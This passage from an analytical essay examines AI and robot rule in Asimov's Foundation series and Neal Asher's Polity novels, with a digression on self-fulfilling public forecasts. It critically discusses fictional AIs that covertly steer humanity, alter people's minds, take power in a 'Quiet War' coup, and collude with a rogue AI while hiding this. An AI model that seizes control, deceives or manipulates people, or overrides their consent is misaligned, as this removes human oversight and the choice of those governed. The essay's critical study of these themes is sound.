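The first condition comes from the physics of gases. Nobody can say where one molecule will go next, but the pressure of the whole gas is easy to predict, because the individual movements average out. People who decide independently average out in a similar way. If each of N people is equally likely to choose either of two options, the share choosing the first will typically miss 50 per cent by about

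50 / √N percentage points

For a hundred people this is 5 points. For a quadrillion it is less than two millionths of a point.

The formula holds only if people decide independently. A published forecast may push everyone in the same direction, so that their deviations add up instead of cancelling out. Forecasts can't affect the molecules of a gas, which the novelist Gregory Benford calls "absolutely ignorant" in a conference discussion published in *Building on Isaac Asimov's Foundation* (Bear, Benford and Brin, 1997). He thinks a gas is not a very good model for a society.

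Seldon gets round the problem by recording his forecasts and locking them in a vault on Terminus, which opens after each crisis has come to a head. The people of Terminus know that he had a plan but not what he forecast for them. Even knowing that the plan exists may disturb it. In a passage that Shmoop's *Foundation Duty Quotes* reprints, Salvor Hardin, the first mayor, fears that he has disturbed the plan because he "knew too much". He has tried not to let his foresight affect his actions, but he can't tell whether he has succeeded.

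The Second Foundation hides for a different reason, to keep people making their own effort. Wimmer and Wilkins, in *Foundation's Edge by Isaac Asimov*, describe how the people of Terminus came to believe, almost mystically, that it would step in and take care of everything. It staged its own destruction so that they would rely on themselves again. Economists have studied the accuracy of the forecast, which is a separate matter.

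### A forecast that comes true after publication

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible in principle, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in 1954 with *The Predictability of Social Events*, which considered prices, and Herbert Simon replied the same year with a paper on elections. Both papers relied on the same mathematical theorem.

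*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple account of the result. A public forecast, unlike a private one, may alter the event it predicts. The question is whether some public forecast will come true even after people have reacted to it.

Suppose that a candidate has 30 per cent support when there is no forecast. Some voters like to back a popular candidate, so every point in a published forecast adds 0.4 of a point:

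actual support = 30 + 0.4 × published figure

| Published figure | Actual support | Forecast is |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – |
| 30 | 42 | 12 points too low |
| 42 | 46.8 | 4.8 points too low |
| 50 | 50 | Correct |
| 60 | 54 | 6 points too high |

If a forecaster publishes the private figure, 30, the forecast will be wrong. Publishing the corrected figure, 42, will also be wrong. The right figure to publish is 50, because it already includes the reaction to its publication. The forecaster can find it by setting the published figure P equal to the result, so that P = 30 + 0.4P, which gives P = 50.

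The general proof needs two conditions. The result must be bounded, as support is between 0 and 100 per cent, and it must be continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes it jump. If the published forecast is 0, the actual result can't be lower, and if it is 100, the result can't be higher. At some forecast between 0 and 100, inclusive, the two must therefore be equal, and that forecast will come true.

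This can fail without continuity. Suppose support is 60 per cent when the published figure is 50 or less, and 40 per cent when it is higher, because supporters stay at home once they feel safe. Then no published figure is correct. Such a jump is less likely in a huge population, where people lose interest at different points, so Asimov's first condition makes his second less necessary.

Finding a correct forecast, however, is much harder than proving that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that on the 1954 account the forecaster must know exactly how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast. If the forecast sways the voters in the example half as much, so that each point adds only 0.2, the correct figure falls from 50 to 37.5. A forecaster who doesn't know how much people trust him may never find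 the correct figure.

Later work on the question has produced mixed results. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find forecasts that shape events and still pass demanding tests of accuracy. But it also proves that a forecaster can pass those tests while steering events to where its forecasts have the greatest possible loss, the usual measure of prediction error.

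Seldon might reasonably say that he could not measure how a quadrillion people would react, and that his plan covers a thousand years of events rather than a single vote. He may therefore have had a practical reason for silence, but silence was not logically necessary, because knowing about a forecast doesn't in itself make it false.

### Predicting and steering

Daneel and Seldon also want a particular future, and they may need silence to get it. Suppose the candidate in the example is dangerous, and Daneel wants his support to stay at 30 per cent. Publishing any forecast above zero would raise it, and the only truthful forecast would raise it to 50. Publishing a forecast of zero would keep it at 30, but the forecast would be a lie. Daneel can therefore get the result he wants only by deceiving the voters or telling them nothing.

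The same holds for a plan that people would reject if they heard of it. Seldon could perhaps predict how they would react to an announcement and publish a correct forecast that his plan would fail, but the forecast would not prevent the failure.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning what people will do from steering them towards something easier to predict or more useful to the forecaster. A truthful public forecast can do either, because more than one forecast could come true. For example, a trusted authority could correctly predict either a run on a bank or few withdrawals, because customers would act on whichever forecast it announced. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines this choice and looks for ways to stop a forecaster from picking the forecast that suits its own goals. Ending Seldon's secrecy would therefore not be enough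 to give people control, because they would also need to know which other forecasts would have come true.

### Gaia and the two empires

Even when its predictions are kept secret, psychohistory can fail, because it deals with crowds and one unusual person can upset it. About three centuries after Seldon, a mutant called the Mule, who can control other people's emotions, conquers the Foundation. The Second Foundation eventually defeats him and repairs Seldon's plan.

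In *Foundation's Edge*, the plan is going so well that Golan Trevize, a young councilman on Terminus, concludes the Second Foundation must still be running things, although nearly everyone thinks it is extinct. The Mayor, Harla Branno, secretly agrees and sends him into space to draw it out. On Trantor, Stor Gendibal of the Second Foundation has noticed that someone stronger is manipulating his organization. All of them end up near the planet Gaia.

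Everything on Gaia, including the animals, plants and rocks, shares in one mind. Its people keep an individual awareness of their own, but they also think and feel as parts of the whole. Gaia wants to extend this mind to the entire Galaxy, which would then be called Galaxia. As Kirkus Reviews noted in 1982, Gaia has engineered the meeting to force Trevize to decide what happens to the Galaxy. He has three options:

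- Branno's Foundation can conquer the Galaxy and found a Second Empire five hundred years early.
- The Second Foundation can wait for the empire that Seldon planned and secretly control it.
- Gaia can grow into Galaxia.

Reger sees the two empires as twin forms of enlightened despotism. Wimmer and Wilkins think Asimov set out to show that neither Foundation is fit to lead. Gendibal, for example, is alarmed that Gaia might let others build the Second Empire and then step in as its real ruler, which is what the Second Foundation itself plans to do.

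*Forward and Backward with the Foundation* makes a more basic objection to the list, which is that in every serious option a group that knows better rules people without asking them. Trevize can't choose a federation of free planets, a Galaxy left to itself, or a delay while people discuss the matter. Because Gaia drew up the options, it had already made much of the decision.

Trevize chooses Gaia, although he doesn't like the idea. Galaxia will take a very long time to form, so it is the only one of the three options that people could still undo if he turned out to be wrong, which makes it a sensible choice under uncertainty. But Gaia then adjusts the minds of Branno and Gendibal, so that each goes home pleased with a small victory and believes that Gaia doesn't exist. That makes the choice very hard to undo, because people don't know that anyone has made it.

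### Humanity as something a robot can point to

In *Foundation and Earth*, Trevize goes looking for Earth to learn whether he chose correctly. He finds it radioactive and dead, and finds Daneel on the Moon. Daneel says he was responsible for both psychohistory and Gaia.

Daneel tried to make the Zeroth Law workable through psychohistory and Galaxia, despite Vasilia's objection that nobody can point to humanity. Psychohistory would let a robot calculate what was good for humanity. Galaxia would change human beings to fit the law better, by making humanity a single being that could be hurt and could say so, as one person can.

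Galaxia might resemble perfect self-government, since nobody would rule anybody else and every person would have some part in every decision. The essay on the series grants that Gaia doesn't rule over its own people as the other candidates would, but objects that the rest of the Galaxy hasn't asked to join. Trevize himself thinks Gaia is the best solution but doesn't want to be part of it.

People who joined the shared mind would presumably be glad they had, but that is poor evidence that joining was good for them, because the mind would have changed what they wanted. Williamson's humanoids could also make their patients content.

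Trevize finally gives a new reason for his choice. Psychohistory assumes that humans are the only intelligent species that matters, which may be false outside the Galaxy. Reger quotes Trevize's conclusion that the only true defence is a Galaxia "which cannot be turned against itself". Invaders could not divide Galaxia as they could rival human states, because it would be a single mind.

Nobody in the novel has seen any invaders, though Trevize looks uneasily at Fallom, who is no longer quite human, and wonders whether the danger is already among them. An ordinary alliance might also be enough to meet an attack. Trevize now values Galaxia because nothing could divide it, which is hard to reconcile with his original reason for choosing it, that people could undo it. Both may be true for a few centuries, while Galaxia is still forming. Once it is complete, nobody will be left outside it to object,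 and nobody may notice if the one mind makes a mistake.

### Can one man consent for the Galaxy?

Daneel has spent twenty thousand years making decisions for humanity, yet he wants a human being, Trevize, to make this one. This is partly because Trevize tends to reach the right conclusion from too little evidence. Daneel, who knows what happened to Giskard, doesn't trust his own calculations enough to make the decision himself.

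The novelist David Brin suggests another reason in the discussion with Bear and colleagues. The Zeroth Law may permit a robot to change the human condition, but the other Laws still trouble it "like an itch to be scratched". If a human orders the change, the robot is also obeying the Second Law. Brin thinks the robots shaped Trevize from childhood to believe he was always right, so he would one day order them to do what they had already decided. Asimov's own account is kinder to Daneel. In it, Daneel manoeuvred Trevize into making the choice but did not tamper with the choice itself.

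On that account, Trevize was free to reject Gaia. He disliked it and chose it anyway, so Daneel had not simply found somebody who already agreed with him. Letting a human decide is also a change from *Robots and Empire*, in which Giskard let Earth become uninhabitable without asking anybody.

Trevize's decision still isn't the Galaxy's consent, because no one elected him to speak for its people and they don't know that he did. His gift, if he has it, makes him a good adviser, but even a surgeon who has never made a wrong diagnosis must ask the patient before operating. In "Franchise", Multivac at least questioned Norman Muller to work out what the other voters wanted, while Gaia asks Trevize only what he thinks is right.

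The gift is also hard to check. A man who has been right about a hundred small matters may still be wrong about the next thousand years, and nobody will know until long after his death. Daneel could search twenty-five million worlds for a suitable judge and decide when to approach him and what to tell him, so he could have found an honest person to approve almost any plan.

Galaxia could have come closer to real consent by inviting planets to join one at a time and letting them refuse. It expects to need centuries anyway, so there would have been time to ask each one.

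### The robots' opponents, 1997 to 1999

After Asimov died in 1992, his estate authorised three American novelists to continue the series. Benford wrote *Foundation's Fear* (1997), Greg Bear wrote *Foundation and Chaos* (1998), and Brin wrote *Foundation's Triumph* (1999). All three books take place during Seldon's life, and together they cast doubt on Daneel's record.

At the 1996 discussion, Brin had said that Asimov kept finding flaws in his previous solution. Seldon's plan treated people as if they had no effective free will, until the Mule upset it. The Second Foundation could deal with such accidents, but it threatened to become a permanent ruling class. Robots have no children and so can't found a dynasty, which made them "trustworthy eunuchs", like the officials of imperial China. But they also reversed the roles of master and servant, since the robots now had memory and free will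 while people had become predictable. Galaxia was meant to put humanity back in charge. Brin calls it a robot's idea of godhood, simple and predictable, with the robots still guiding it out of sight.

Benford's doubts concern what a guardian can know. In his novel, the Empire as a whole learns things that none of its members, and perhaps no single society within it, knows. Hayek had said something similar about markets. If Benford is right, even a guardian who had watched the Empire throughout its history would not understand everything that kept it going.

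His novel also suggests that robots prepared the Galaxy for human settlers. Asimov's Galaxy contains almost no other intelligent life, and in the new trilogy this is because robots removed it before the settlers arrived. *Foundation's Triumph* returns to the subject with a minor official who has noticed a pattern in the soil. Carey's review of the novel explains that machines had churned up the ground on nearly every inhabited planet. The people living there do not know why. Neither the Zeroth Law nor a First Law that protects only human beings would have stopped the robots.

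The trilogy divides the robots into factions. Daneel's followers, the Giskardians, accept the Zeroth Law, while the Calvinians, who revere Susan Calvin, consider it heresy. The Calvinians believe that robots should obey people and that people should know the truth about their own past. Calvin is a strange figure for them to revere, since she advised Byerley to leave the Machines alone. In *Foundation and Chaos*, the Calvinians work against Daneel around the time of Seldon's trial. An accident in space frees one of Daneel's own robots, Lodovik Trema, from the compulsion of the Laws, and he has to judge for himself which side is right.

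Brin mainly criticizes Daneel for keeping humanity childish and then using that childishness as a reason to stay in control. For thousands of years the robots' Empire has suppressed new ideas and prevented any renaissance. Brin told the discussion that its people are "allowed to cut our own meat, and think we're in charge". He compared the arrangement to Williamson's humanoids but found it far better hidden. Colonial governments likewise argued that their subjects were not ready to govern themselves, while giving them little chance to practise.

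Daneel can answer that some of the worlds that break free "go nuts", as Brin himself accepts, and that a society with powerful enough technology could destroy its neighbours along with itself. The Empire also gave most people a long peace. But because the robots stepped in, nobody can say how many of those worlds would have recovered, and people who never hear about earlier disasters can't learn from them. This kind of danger might justify a guardian, but it gives no obvious reason to hide his existence from the people he protects.

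The Calvinians aren't an attractive alternative either. They have also hidden for thousands of years, and they have not told people the truth they say people deserve. Even if they obeyed humans, they would have to decide which ones, since Seldon and the Emperor would give them different orders.

In Brin's *Foundation's Triumph*, Dors makes the most careful criticism. She accepts that the good of humanity comes before that of individuals, and that the Calvinians were wrong to reject the Zeroth Law. But she is upset that Giskard and Daneel went ahead "without consulting any humans at all". They could easily have consulted D.G. Baley, a friend and a Settler who had travelled to Earth with them, and whose people had as much at stake as anyone.

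Asimov never wrote the end of the story, and he may not have meant Galaxia to succeed. From the beginning, he introduced the *Foundation* stories with extracts from an encyclopedia, which a Galaxy with only one mind would have little use for. The edition he quotes was published on Terminus about a thousand years after Seldon, some five centuries after Trevize chose Galaxia.

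## The Quiet War and AI government in Asher's Polity, from 2001

In Neal Asher's Polity, everyone knows that AIs headed by Earth Central govern and that they took over from human beings, whereas hardly anyone in Asimov's Galaxy knew that Daneel was guiding it. Asher invented the Polity in short stories for small magazines and has set most of his novels there since *Gridlinked* (2001). Asher developed the setting without much of a plan, so readers have to piece together the Polity's constitution from adventure stories, most of which take place at its border.

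### How the AIs took over

Asher gives a short history of the Polity on his blog, The Skinner. When people first spread through the solar system, they live under nations, governments of single worlds or moons, and large corporations. These "polities" all use AI for their own gain. The scientist Iversus Skaidon then links his mind directly to an AI, the Craystein Computer, and invents faster-than-light travel before the link kills him. Groups of colonists leave for the stars, most of them frozen in their ships. Soon afterwards the AIs "decide enough is enough" and take over, in what people later call the Quiet War. A second wave of colonists follows under the AIs' guidance and often meets the first.

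Asher doesn't explain there why the governments let their AIs become so powerful, but they may have done so because they were rivals. A state that stopped using AI would have fallen behind those that kept using it, so each had a reason to hand over a little more work.

A passage in Asher's novel *Brass Man* (2005), quoted in the essay *Quiet War* (2026), explains why the public put up with AI rule. It describes the takeover as "a slow usurpation of human political and military power", for which even the word "war" is too dramatic. People had despised their leaders for generations and soon realised that the AIs were better at running everything. They were also very comfortable, which made them hard to talk into a revolution.

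The essay calls the process "mostly voluntary". Kara.Reviews' *The Line of Polity* likewise says the AIs became benevolent dictators without conquering anyone, because they were better at the job. Asher uses harsher language on the blog, where the AIs "firmly take over" in a "relatively bloodless coup". A version of this history on his publisher's website, *An introduction to Neal Asher's Polity Universe books*, leaves out "firmly" but keeps "coup". TV Tropes' *The Polity* describes the Quiet War as a cold war between human governments and the AIs that were replacing them.

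Both descriptions can be right, because they fit different people. The governments lost their power without agreeing to it, while the public, whom nobody had asked, found that it liked the change. The public's comfort with AI rule explains why so few people fought the AIs. But even if people were better off, that doesn't show that they had agreed to it, or that they could have refused once the AIs held the weapons.

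According to *Quiet War*, a similar shift is under way in reality, as people hand decisions to software for convenience and nobody asks for their specific consent. Asher's history also includes a moment when the AIs decided to take charge, so "coup" suits it better than "drift".

Some people evidently did object. The first chapter of Asher's *Brass Man* mentions "AI burn", a device for killing a ship's mind, which had given humans a crude veto over individual machines. The new warship *Jack Ketch* doesn't have one because it was built after the period of extreme paranoia about AIs taking over. The narrator adds that they had taken over by then.

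### Earth Central and its agents

Earth Central heads a hierarchy of AIs, including those that run the planets and the runcibles, gateways that carry people instantly between worlds. In *Gridlinked*, a disaster at the runcible on Samarkand kills thirty thousand people and sends the planet into an ice age, which shows how much a world can depend on its gateway. Warships also have AI minds, and the *Jack Ketch* takes no orders from a human captain.

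Earth Central Security (ECS) is the Polity's army, police and secret service. It employs AIs, androids called Golem, and human soldiers and agents, including Ian Cormac, the hero of *Gridlinked* and several later novels.

Publishers Weekly's *Brass Man* describes people as having considerable freedom while the AIs "make all the important decisions". According to Green Man Review's *Neal Asher's Brass Man*, humans lost any significant political power long ago, and the most powerful AIs set even the heroes on their paths. TV Tropes describes the Polity as a democracy, even among AIs, for only a few rulers, and only when Earth Central chooses to let them vote.

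Parker, in *Neal Asher, Brass Man*, writes that the AIs have gone from servant to mentor. "Mentor" is too mild a word for Earth Central, which has a fleet to enforce its decisions, because a pupil can ignore a mentor's advice. In "The Evitable Conflict", by contrast, Byerley points out that the Machines had no means of making anyone obey them.

Human agents still make some terrible decisions on its behalf. In *The Line of Polity* (2003), a biophysicist named Skellor acquires working Jain technology, left by an extinct alien species. It gives its users enormous power but gradually takes control of them. Skellor captures a Polity dreadnought and threatens the planet Masada. Cormac helps lure him away to Elysium, a community outside the Polity whose huge smelting mirrors can burn a warship.

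The plan works, but when *Brass Man* opens a year later, the death toll is 823,109 and still rising. Cormac had weighed the risk to Elysium against the slaughter of millions on Masada. Horace Blegg, Earth Central's most senior agent, tells him to count "lives saved, not lives destroyed".

Giskard reasoned in much the same way when he let the Earth become radioactive. Cormac had better evidence, because Skellor was already killing people, and Cormac has spent the year at Elysium seeing the effects of what he did. But the people of Elysium had no say in the risk he took with their lives. Only Blegg raises the question of punishment in the scene, when he asks whether Cormac wants to be punished.

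### What citizens get

Polity citizens have everything they need. Medicine has ended disease and aging, so people can live for centuries. Nearly everyone has an augmentation, most commonly an implant that connects the brain to the data network. People can also record their minds, so when Cormac's comrade Gant dies in battle, he carries on in a Golem body.

The AIs let people take risks. Williamson's humanoids confiscated kitchen knives, whereas a Polity citizen may take a holiday on Spatterjay, an ocean planet where almost every animal tries to eat people. Most visitors stay inside a protective dome, but a few go out. Citizens may also choose to die, which the humanoids never allowed. According to TV Tropes, the only real way to die permanently is to become so bored with living that one decides to stop.

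A 2018 *WIRED* article, quoted in gdspoliticalanimal's *The Polity is libertarian space opera done right* (2018), described the Polity as a libertarian utopia with a free market and no paternalistic laws. The description fits private life and business fairly well. The inventor of chainglass, a material as hard as diamond, made a fortune from it, so the AIs don't seem to plan the economy as Asimov's Machines do. But at least one rule is paternalistic. A gridlink, an implant that lets its user talk directly with AIs, is addictive, and according to TV Tropes, users must disconnect after a few years.

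The larger difficulty is that libertarians usually want to limit what a government can do, and humans cannot limit this one. Citizens can spend their money and their long lives as they like, but they can't vote on who makes the law or on war and peace. The Polity fought a long war with the prador, crab-like aliens who attacked it on first contact, and billions of people died. The war ended in an uneasy truce between Earth Central and the prador king. Citizens could not have voted to reject the truce or to seek one sooner.

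They can't change the law's penalties either. Asher writes in *Brass Man* that the AIs normally apply the law harshly and without favour, but Earth Central makes an exception for John Stanton, a former mercenary killer who helped Cormac against Skellor. It arranges for nobody to be looking when Stanton's ship leaves. This may well be wise and merciful, but it means that one mind can both enforce the law and decide when to overlook it, and nobody is in a position to ask for its reasons.

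### How a world joins

A planet must have a runcible to join the Polity, according to TV Tropes. This requirement is practical in a society that travels mostly by runcible, but it also ties each new world to a network that the AIs run.

*The Line of Polity* suggests a second condition, that a set share of the population must vote for AI rule. Asher doesn't mention this rule in either version of his short history, and at least one community in *Brass Man* enters the Polity without any sign of a ballot. If the rule holds, it is the closest thing to real consent in any of these fictions, since Asimov's characters get no vote on Daneel.

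One vote may not be enough, though, in a society where governments last for centuries. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70 per cent of a planet's people vote to join, that nobody dies, and that the population grows by 1 per cent a year. After a hundred years there are 2.7 times as many people, and only about 26 per cent of them ever voted for the Polity. After two hundred years the share is less than 10 per cent.

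Ordinary states have the same problem in a worse form, since everyone who voted to ratify the American constitution is dead. But Americans can replace their government every few years and amend their constitution, while a vote to join the Polity gives power to rulers who never face another election.

Elysium became part of the Polity by a different route, because it needed help after the battle with Skellor. Its ruler, Dreyden, resisted that help and threatened the rescuers with the same mirrors that had burned the dreadnought. But the damage was so great that without help the community would have fallen apart and many more people would have died. A year later, the Polity has absorbed Elysium and Dreyden is just a businessman there.

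This treatment is generous by the standards of conquest, since he keeps his business and the survivors get hospitals. But a Polity agent had brought the disaster to Elysium. The result is troubling even if the AIs didn't plan it. A government that can wreck a small neighbour while fighting somebody else, and then offer the only available help, will tend to grow whether or not its neighbours want to join.

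### Masada

The clearest case for intervention is Masada, a planet just outside the Polity's border. Humans can't breathe its air. A religious elite, the Theocracy, lives in giant orbiting cylinders and uses the people on the surface as slave labour. Orbital lasers can kill anyone who disobeys. Rebels survive in caves, out of the lasers' reach, and hope the Polity will come. Pan Macmillan's *The Line of Polity* (2009) quotes the *Guardian*'s description of the book as a story of rebels "trying to qualify for humanitarian aid".

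The Polity's official policy is not to interfere with other governments, but TV Tropes describes several loopholes. Polity citizens may arm foreign rebels as long as the equipment isn't military grade, and even equipment they consider obsolete outclasses anything found elsewhere. The autodoc, a small robot surgeon as common in the Polity as a fire extinguisher, is enough to give the Masadan rebels a great advantage. If somebody harms a Polity citizen, ECS drops the policy altogether.

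Stanton's sister leads the rebels on Masada, and he smuggles in weapons for them. One rebel, a cyborg named Fethan, also works for ECS. Earth Central can therefore say it respects Masada's independence while its agents and citizens help overthrow the government.

It is hard to sympathize with that government, whose slaves need their masters' equipment to breathe and so can't vote, protest or walk away. The Hierarch, who heads the Theocracy, can send commands directly into his troops' brain implants, and Kara.Reviews notes that he begins to imagine the whole Theocracy as a single mind, his own. Daneel planned something similar for the Galaxy, with kinder intentions. Masada's slaves would have far more control over their own lives under AIs who let them live as they please, while non-interference would protect only their masters' independence.

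Masada is an easy test, however, because Asher made the alternative so bad. When an interviewer asked in 2004 why he had chosen a theocracy, he called it a one-off and admitted he had needed some bad guys. The exchange appears on The Skinner with his *Interview for Ali Mirenayat* (2020). A harder test would be a peaceful and reasonably fair democracy that preferred to stay out of the Polity.

*War Bodies* (2023) comes a little closer. During the war with the prador, Polity AIs rediscover a planet whose people, the Cyberat, reject AI and replace most of their own bodies with machinery. Letson (2023) explains in *Russell Letson Reviews War Bodies by Neal Asher* that the Polity sets out to undermine their rulers so that it can send a Cyberat army against the prador on another world. The rulers care more about keeping power than about Cyberat beliefs, so they too represent their people poorly.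 But the Polity wants to remove them because it needs soldiers. Letson finds the AIs' ruthlessness quite troubling, although he notes that they are fighting for survival.

Spatterjay has a milder arrangement. Centuries after the war, it is a ward of the Polity rather than a member, so the AIs can evidently leave a world partly to itself, though the Polity remains its guardian.

### Leaving the Polity

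Individuals can leave the Polity. The publisher's sample of *Line War* (2008) on OverDrive mentions continuous emigration across the border by humans and AIs "searching for something new or fleeing something old". Daneel's subjects lacked this freedom because they had never heard of him and so couldn't choose to escape his rule.

But emigrants must give up their homes and, in many places, the medicine that would have kept them alive for centuries. The Polity may also catch up with them, as it often did with the first wave of colonists. Its border is still moving outwards, mostly towards the centre of the galaxy. Conflicts along the border are common enough to have a name, Line wars, and ECS usually ends them quickly.

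A whole world can apparently leave too. TV Tropes lists only two that have, and both came under human control. The first became a theocracy, immediately used an antimatter bomb on a Polity city, and was destroyed by the Polity. The second rejoined eighty years later, when its people were living in primitive tribes.

These cases are weak evidence that humans can't manage without AIs, because there are only two planets and Asher chose what happened to them. The second may show only that humans can't take over without training. If AIs have run a planet's power, hospitals and transport for generations, few people there will know how to run them, so the planet may collapse when the AIs leave, even though humans could have learned. The rebels in "The Life and Times of Multivac" faced this problem when Bakst disabled Multivac. An AI government that wanted people to have a real right to leave could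 first train them to run these services.

### The Separatists

The Separatists want to take their worlds out of the Polity, and the novels mostly show them as terrorists. Arian Pelter, the villain of *Gridlinked*, is murderous and unstable, and uses a brass android called Mr Crane as a killing machine. Skellor worked with the Separatists before the Jain technology took him over. TV Tropes complains that none of the Separatists considers that even a local constable in the Polity carries more firepower than most terrorist cells, and says that they are too often the puppets of someone using Jain technology.

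The Separatists' grievance doesn't depend on any of this. The AIs took power in a coup, and no human has been able to vote them out since. A Separatist born in the Polity never agreed to its government and has to leave home if he dislikes it. The AIs' good government doesn't answer his objection, just as good railways didn't stop many colonies from demanding independence from the empires that built them.

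His neighbours have a grievance against him too. If most of them are content with AI rule, a Separatist who forces the planet out takes away a government they accept, and a bomb kills people who had no more say in the Quiet War than he did. If worlds can resign, he ought to try persuading the others first. Perhaps Separatists have tried and lost, or perhaps the AIs don't allow a vote unless they expect to win it. Which of these is true matters greatly to the Separatists' case, and the two known departures don't settle it.

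The Polity treats its opponents more roughly than Asimov's Machines treated the Society for Humanity. The Machines arranged for their opponents to lose their positions, while Cormac hunts Pelter down and kills him. Pelter at least knows who his enemy is and why, whereas Vrasayana never learned who had acted against his iodine plant or why. Pelter has also killed people, while the Society's members had only ignored the Machines' advice.

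Asher told *WIRED* that stories are about conflict and that there isn't much of it inside the Polity. A Separatist who only wrote pamphlets and held meetings would give a space opera little conflict, so the novels are a poor guide to how many such people there are, or to how the AIs would treat a peaceful movement that was starting to win.

### Rulers without ambition

In the 2017 interview with Ali Mirenayat, Asher called the Polity a utopia that works because the benevolent AIs running it don't have the drives of human politicians. He regards the politicians' "scramble for power and money" as a product of evolution. AIs did not evolve by competing for food and mates, so they needn't have inherited it.

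Susan Calvin made a similar case for robots, which she thought could not be corrupt. Her argument has some merit, since an AI has no use for bribes and no relatives to favor. But greed is only one reason for taking power, and the AIs did take it. Daneel wanted nothing for himself and still spent twenty thousand years adjusting people's minds. A ruler that wants to do good will usually find power useful, and the more certain it is of being right, the less reason it will see to give that power back.

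Not all of Asher's AIs are benevolent. In *Dark Intelligence* (2015) and its sequels, an AI called Penny Royal, which went mad after obeying a monstrous order in the war, grants people's wishes in hideous ways. Some old war machines come to despise humanity. In a later novel, even Earth Central colludes with a rogue AI named Erebus. SelfAwarePatterns' *The Technician* (2025) describes the AIs' rule as "more or less" benign and warns that "more or less" is an important qualification. If some AIs can turn out like this, a ruler isn't safe just because it is an AI, and citizens would need some way to tell whether theirs is.

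Asher distrusts human governments much more. In a Barnes & Noble interview, *All About A.I., Sprawling Future Histories, and Dino-Men*, he said that the thing in his books closest to a real fear was "the technology to utterly control the populace" in the hands of an authoritarian government. He was thinking of his Owner novels, which are set in a brutal near future ruled by humans. But the Polity has such technology too. In *Brass Man*, Cormac complains that Blegg has tampered with his mind before. The important difference between the two settings is the character of the rulers, which readers have to accept on Asher's word.

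TV Tropes accuses Asher of repeatedly claiming that a dictatorship of AIs is better than anything humans could run. He denies having any message, and told *WIRED*, "I just wrote it as I saw it." Either way, his novels can't be evidence that AIs would govern well, because he decides how well they govern.

The invention can still be useful. Readers can assume that Earth Central is kind and competent, then ask whether the Separatists have anything left to complain about. They do, because nobody asked for their consent and they can't vote Earth Central out. The Polity's citizens are in a worse position than the readers, because no author assures them that their ruler is good. They must judge it by what it lets them see, and if they are wrong, they can't wait for it to die. *Quiet War*, quoting Elon Musk, counts a human dictator's eventual death as the one consolation of living under one.

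## What the Polity's rulers conceal, in novels from 2006 to today

The people of the Polity know that AIs govern them, but they don't always know what the AIs are doing. In *Polity Agent* (2006) and *Line War* (2008), the fourth and fifth novels about Ian Cormac, a renegade AI called Erebus attacks the Polity and kills millions of people. Cormac finds out that Earth Central thought humanity was stagnating and so colluded with Erebus.

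### The Legate's gifts

Erebus fights using Jain technology, the same alien technology that had taken over Skellor. It lies dormant in small objects called nodes until somebody picks one up. According to TV Tropes, its makers designed it to respond to arrogance in advanced beings and to cause extinction through the empires its users try to build. GamesRadar+'s *BOOK REVIEW Line War* says the technology has already destroyed four alien civilisations.

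In *Polity Agent*, refugees arrive through a runcible from eight hundred years in the future. They have escaped the end of the Makers, one of those civilisations, who thought they could control Jain technology. A mysterious figure called the Legate is handing out Jain nodes inside the Polity. A crime boss accepts one, hoping for wealth and power, and it consumes him. Another goes to Orlandine, a haiman (a human closely joined to an AI), who suspects a trap and runs away with the node to study it.

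The publisher's summary of *Polity Agent* on Goodreads also raises the question of how an earlier node reached the person who could do the most damage with it, probably Skellor. If his node came from Erebus too, Earth Central's collusion may have led to the disaster at Elysium, where Horace Blegg told Cormac to count the lives he had saved.

The Bookbag's *Polity Agent by Neal Asher* describes Blegg as an immortal survivor of Hiroshima, which is how he appears for most of the series. TV Tropes reports that he finally realises he is Earth Central's avatar. His whole existence has served to give the AI a view from ground level and humanity a legendary guardian. So the advice about Elysium, which seemed to come from an old and experienced man, came from something Earth Central had made. Asimov's Demerzel also passed for human, but he knew that he was a robot.

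Cormac has begun to doubt the AIs by this point. While he recovers from his last fight with Skellor, an AI called Jerusalem removes parts of his memory of it and keeps them until it judges him ready. A doctor might have a good reason to do this for a badly injured patient, but the missing memories include the moment when Cormac moved himself through underspace, the medium starships use to travel faster than light. No human should be able to do this, and Cormac decides not to tell the AIs about his new ability.

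### The war with Erebus

At the end of the prador war, a fleet of AI warships abandoned the Polity. Only some of the AIs went willingly, and Erebus used Jain technology to merge them all into a single mind under its control.

In *Line War*, Erebus kills millions of people on Klurhammon, a farming world with no obvious military value. Its next attacks seem equally pointless, but they draw the defenders away and open a route to Earth. In its review of the novel, *Neal Asher*, on thierstein.net, mentions observers who find Earth Central Security's preparations "a bit too little too late". A reader on LibraryThing's *Line War* page complains that the AIs only react to Erebus and never seem to anticipate it.

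Some of the most useful resistance comes from outside the government. According to SFFWorld's *Line War by Neal Asher*, a ghost named Fiddler Randal lives inside Erebus and plots to destroy it. Randal is apparently what remains of one of the humans Erebus used when it first connected to Jain technology. He recruits Orlandine, who is still hiding from the AIs, and Mr Crane, the brass android that once killed for the Separatists.

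Cormac travels from one part of the war to another, supposedly to track down Erebus, and picks up clues that point to his own superiors. According to another LibraryThing reviewer, he learns that Earth Central had colluded with Erebus since Erebus first found Jain nodes, and had justified this by saying that humanity was stagnating. The reviewer puts the dead at "millions and possibly billions". Cormac kills Earth Central. One of its subminds, a lesser AI that had been part of it, takes over, knowing that he may come back if it does anything similar.

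Tucker (2009) also describes a conspiracy, but includes Jerusalem in it and leaves open whether the two AIs worked together or separately. The extent of the collusion matters, since letting an enemy grow in case it proves useful is less bad than choosing which planets it will attack. Even on the milder reading, Earth Central knew about a danger to everyone in the Polity and hid its part in it.

### War as a cure for stagnation

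Earth Central presumably expected a dangerous enemy to force people to change. The decline of Asimov's Spacers shows that complacency is a reasonable worry, and the Polity has neighbours that would take advantage of it. Jain nodes were also bound to turn up eventually, so Earth Central could have compared its war to a vaccination, with a mild form of the disease protecting people from a serious one later.

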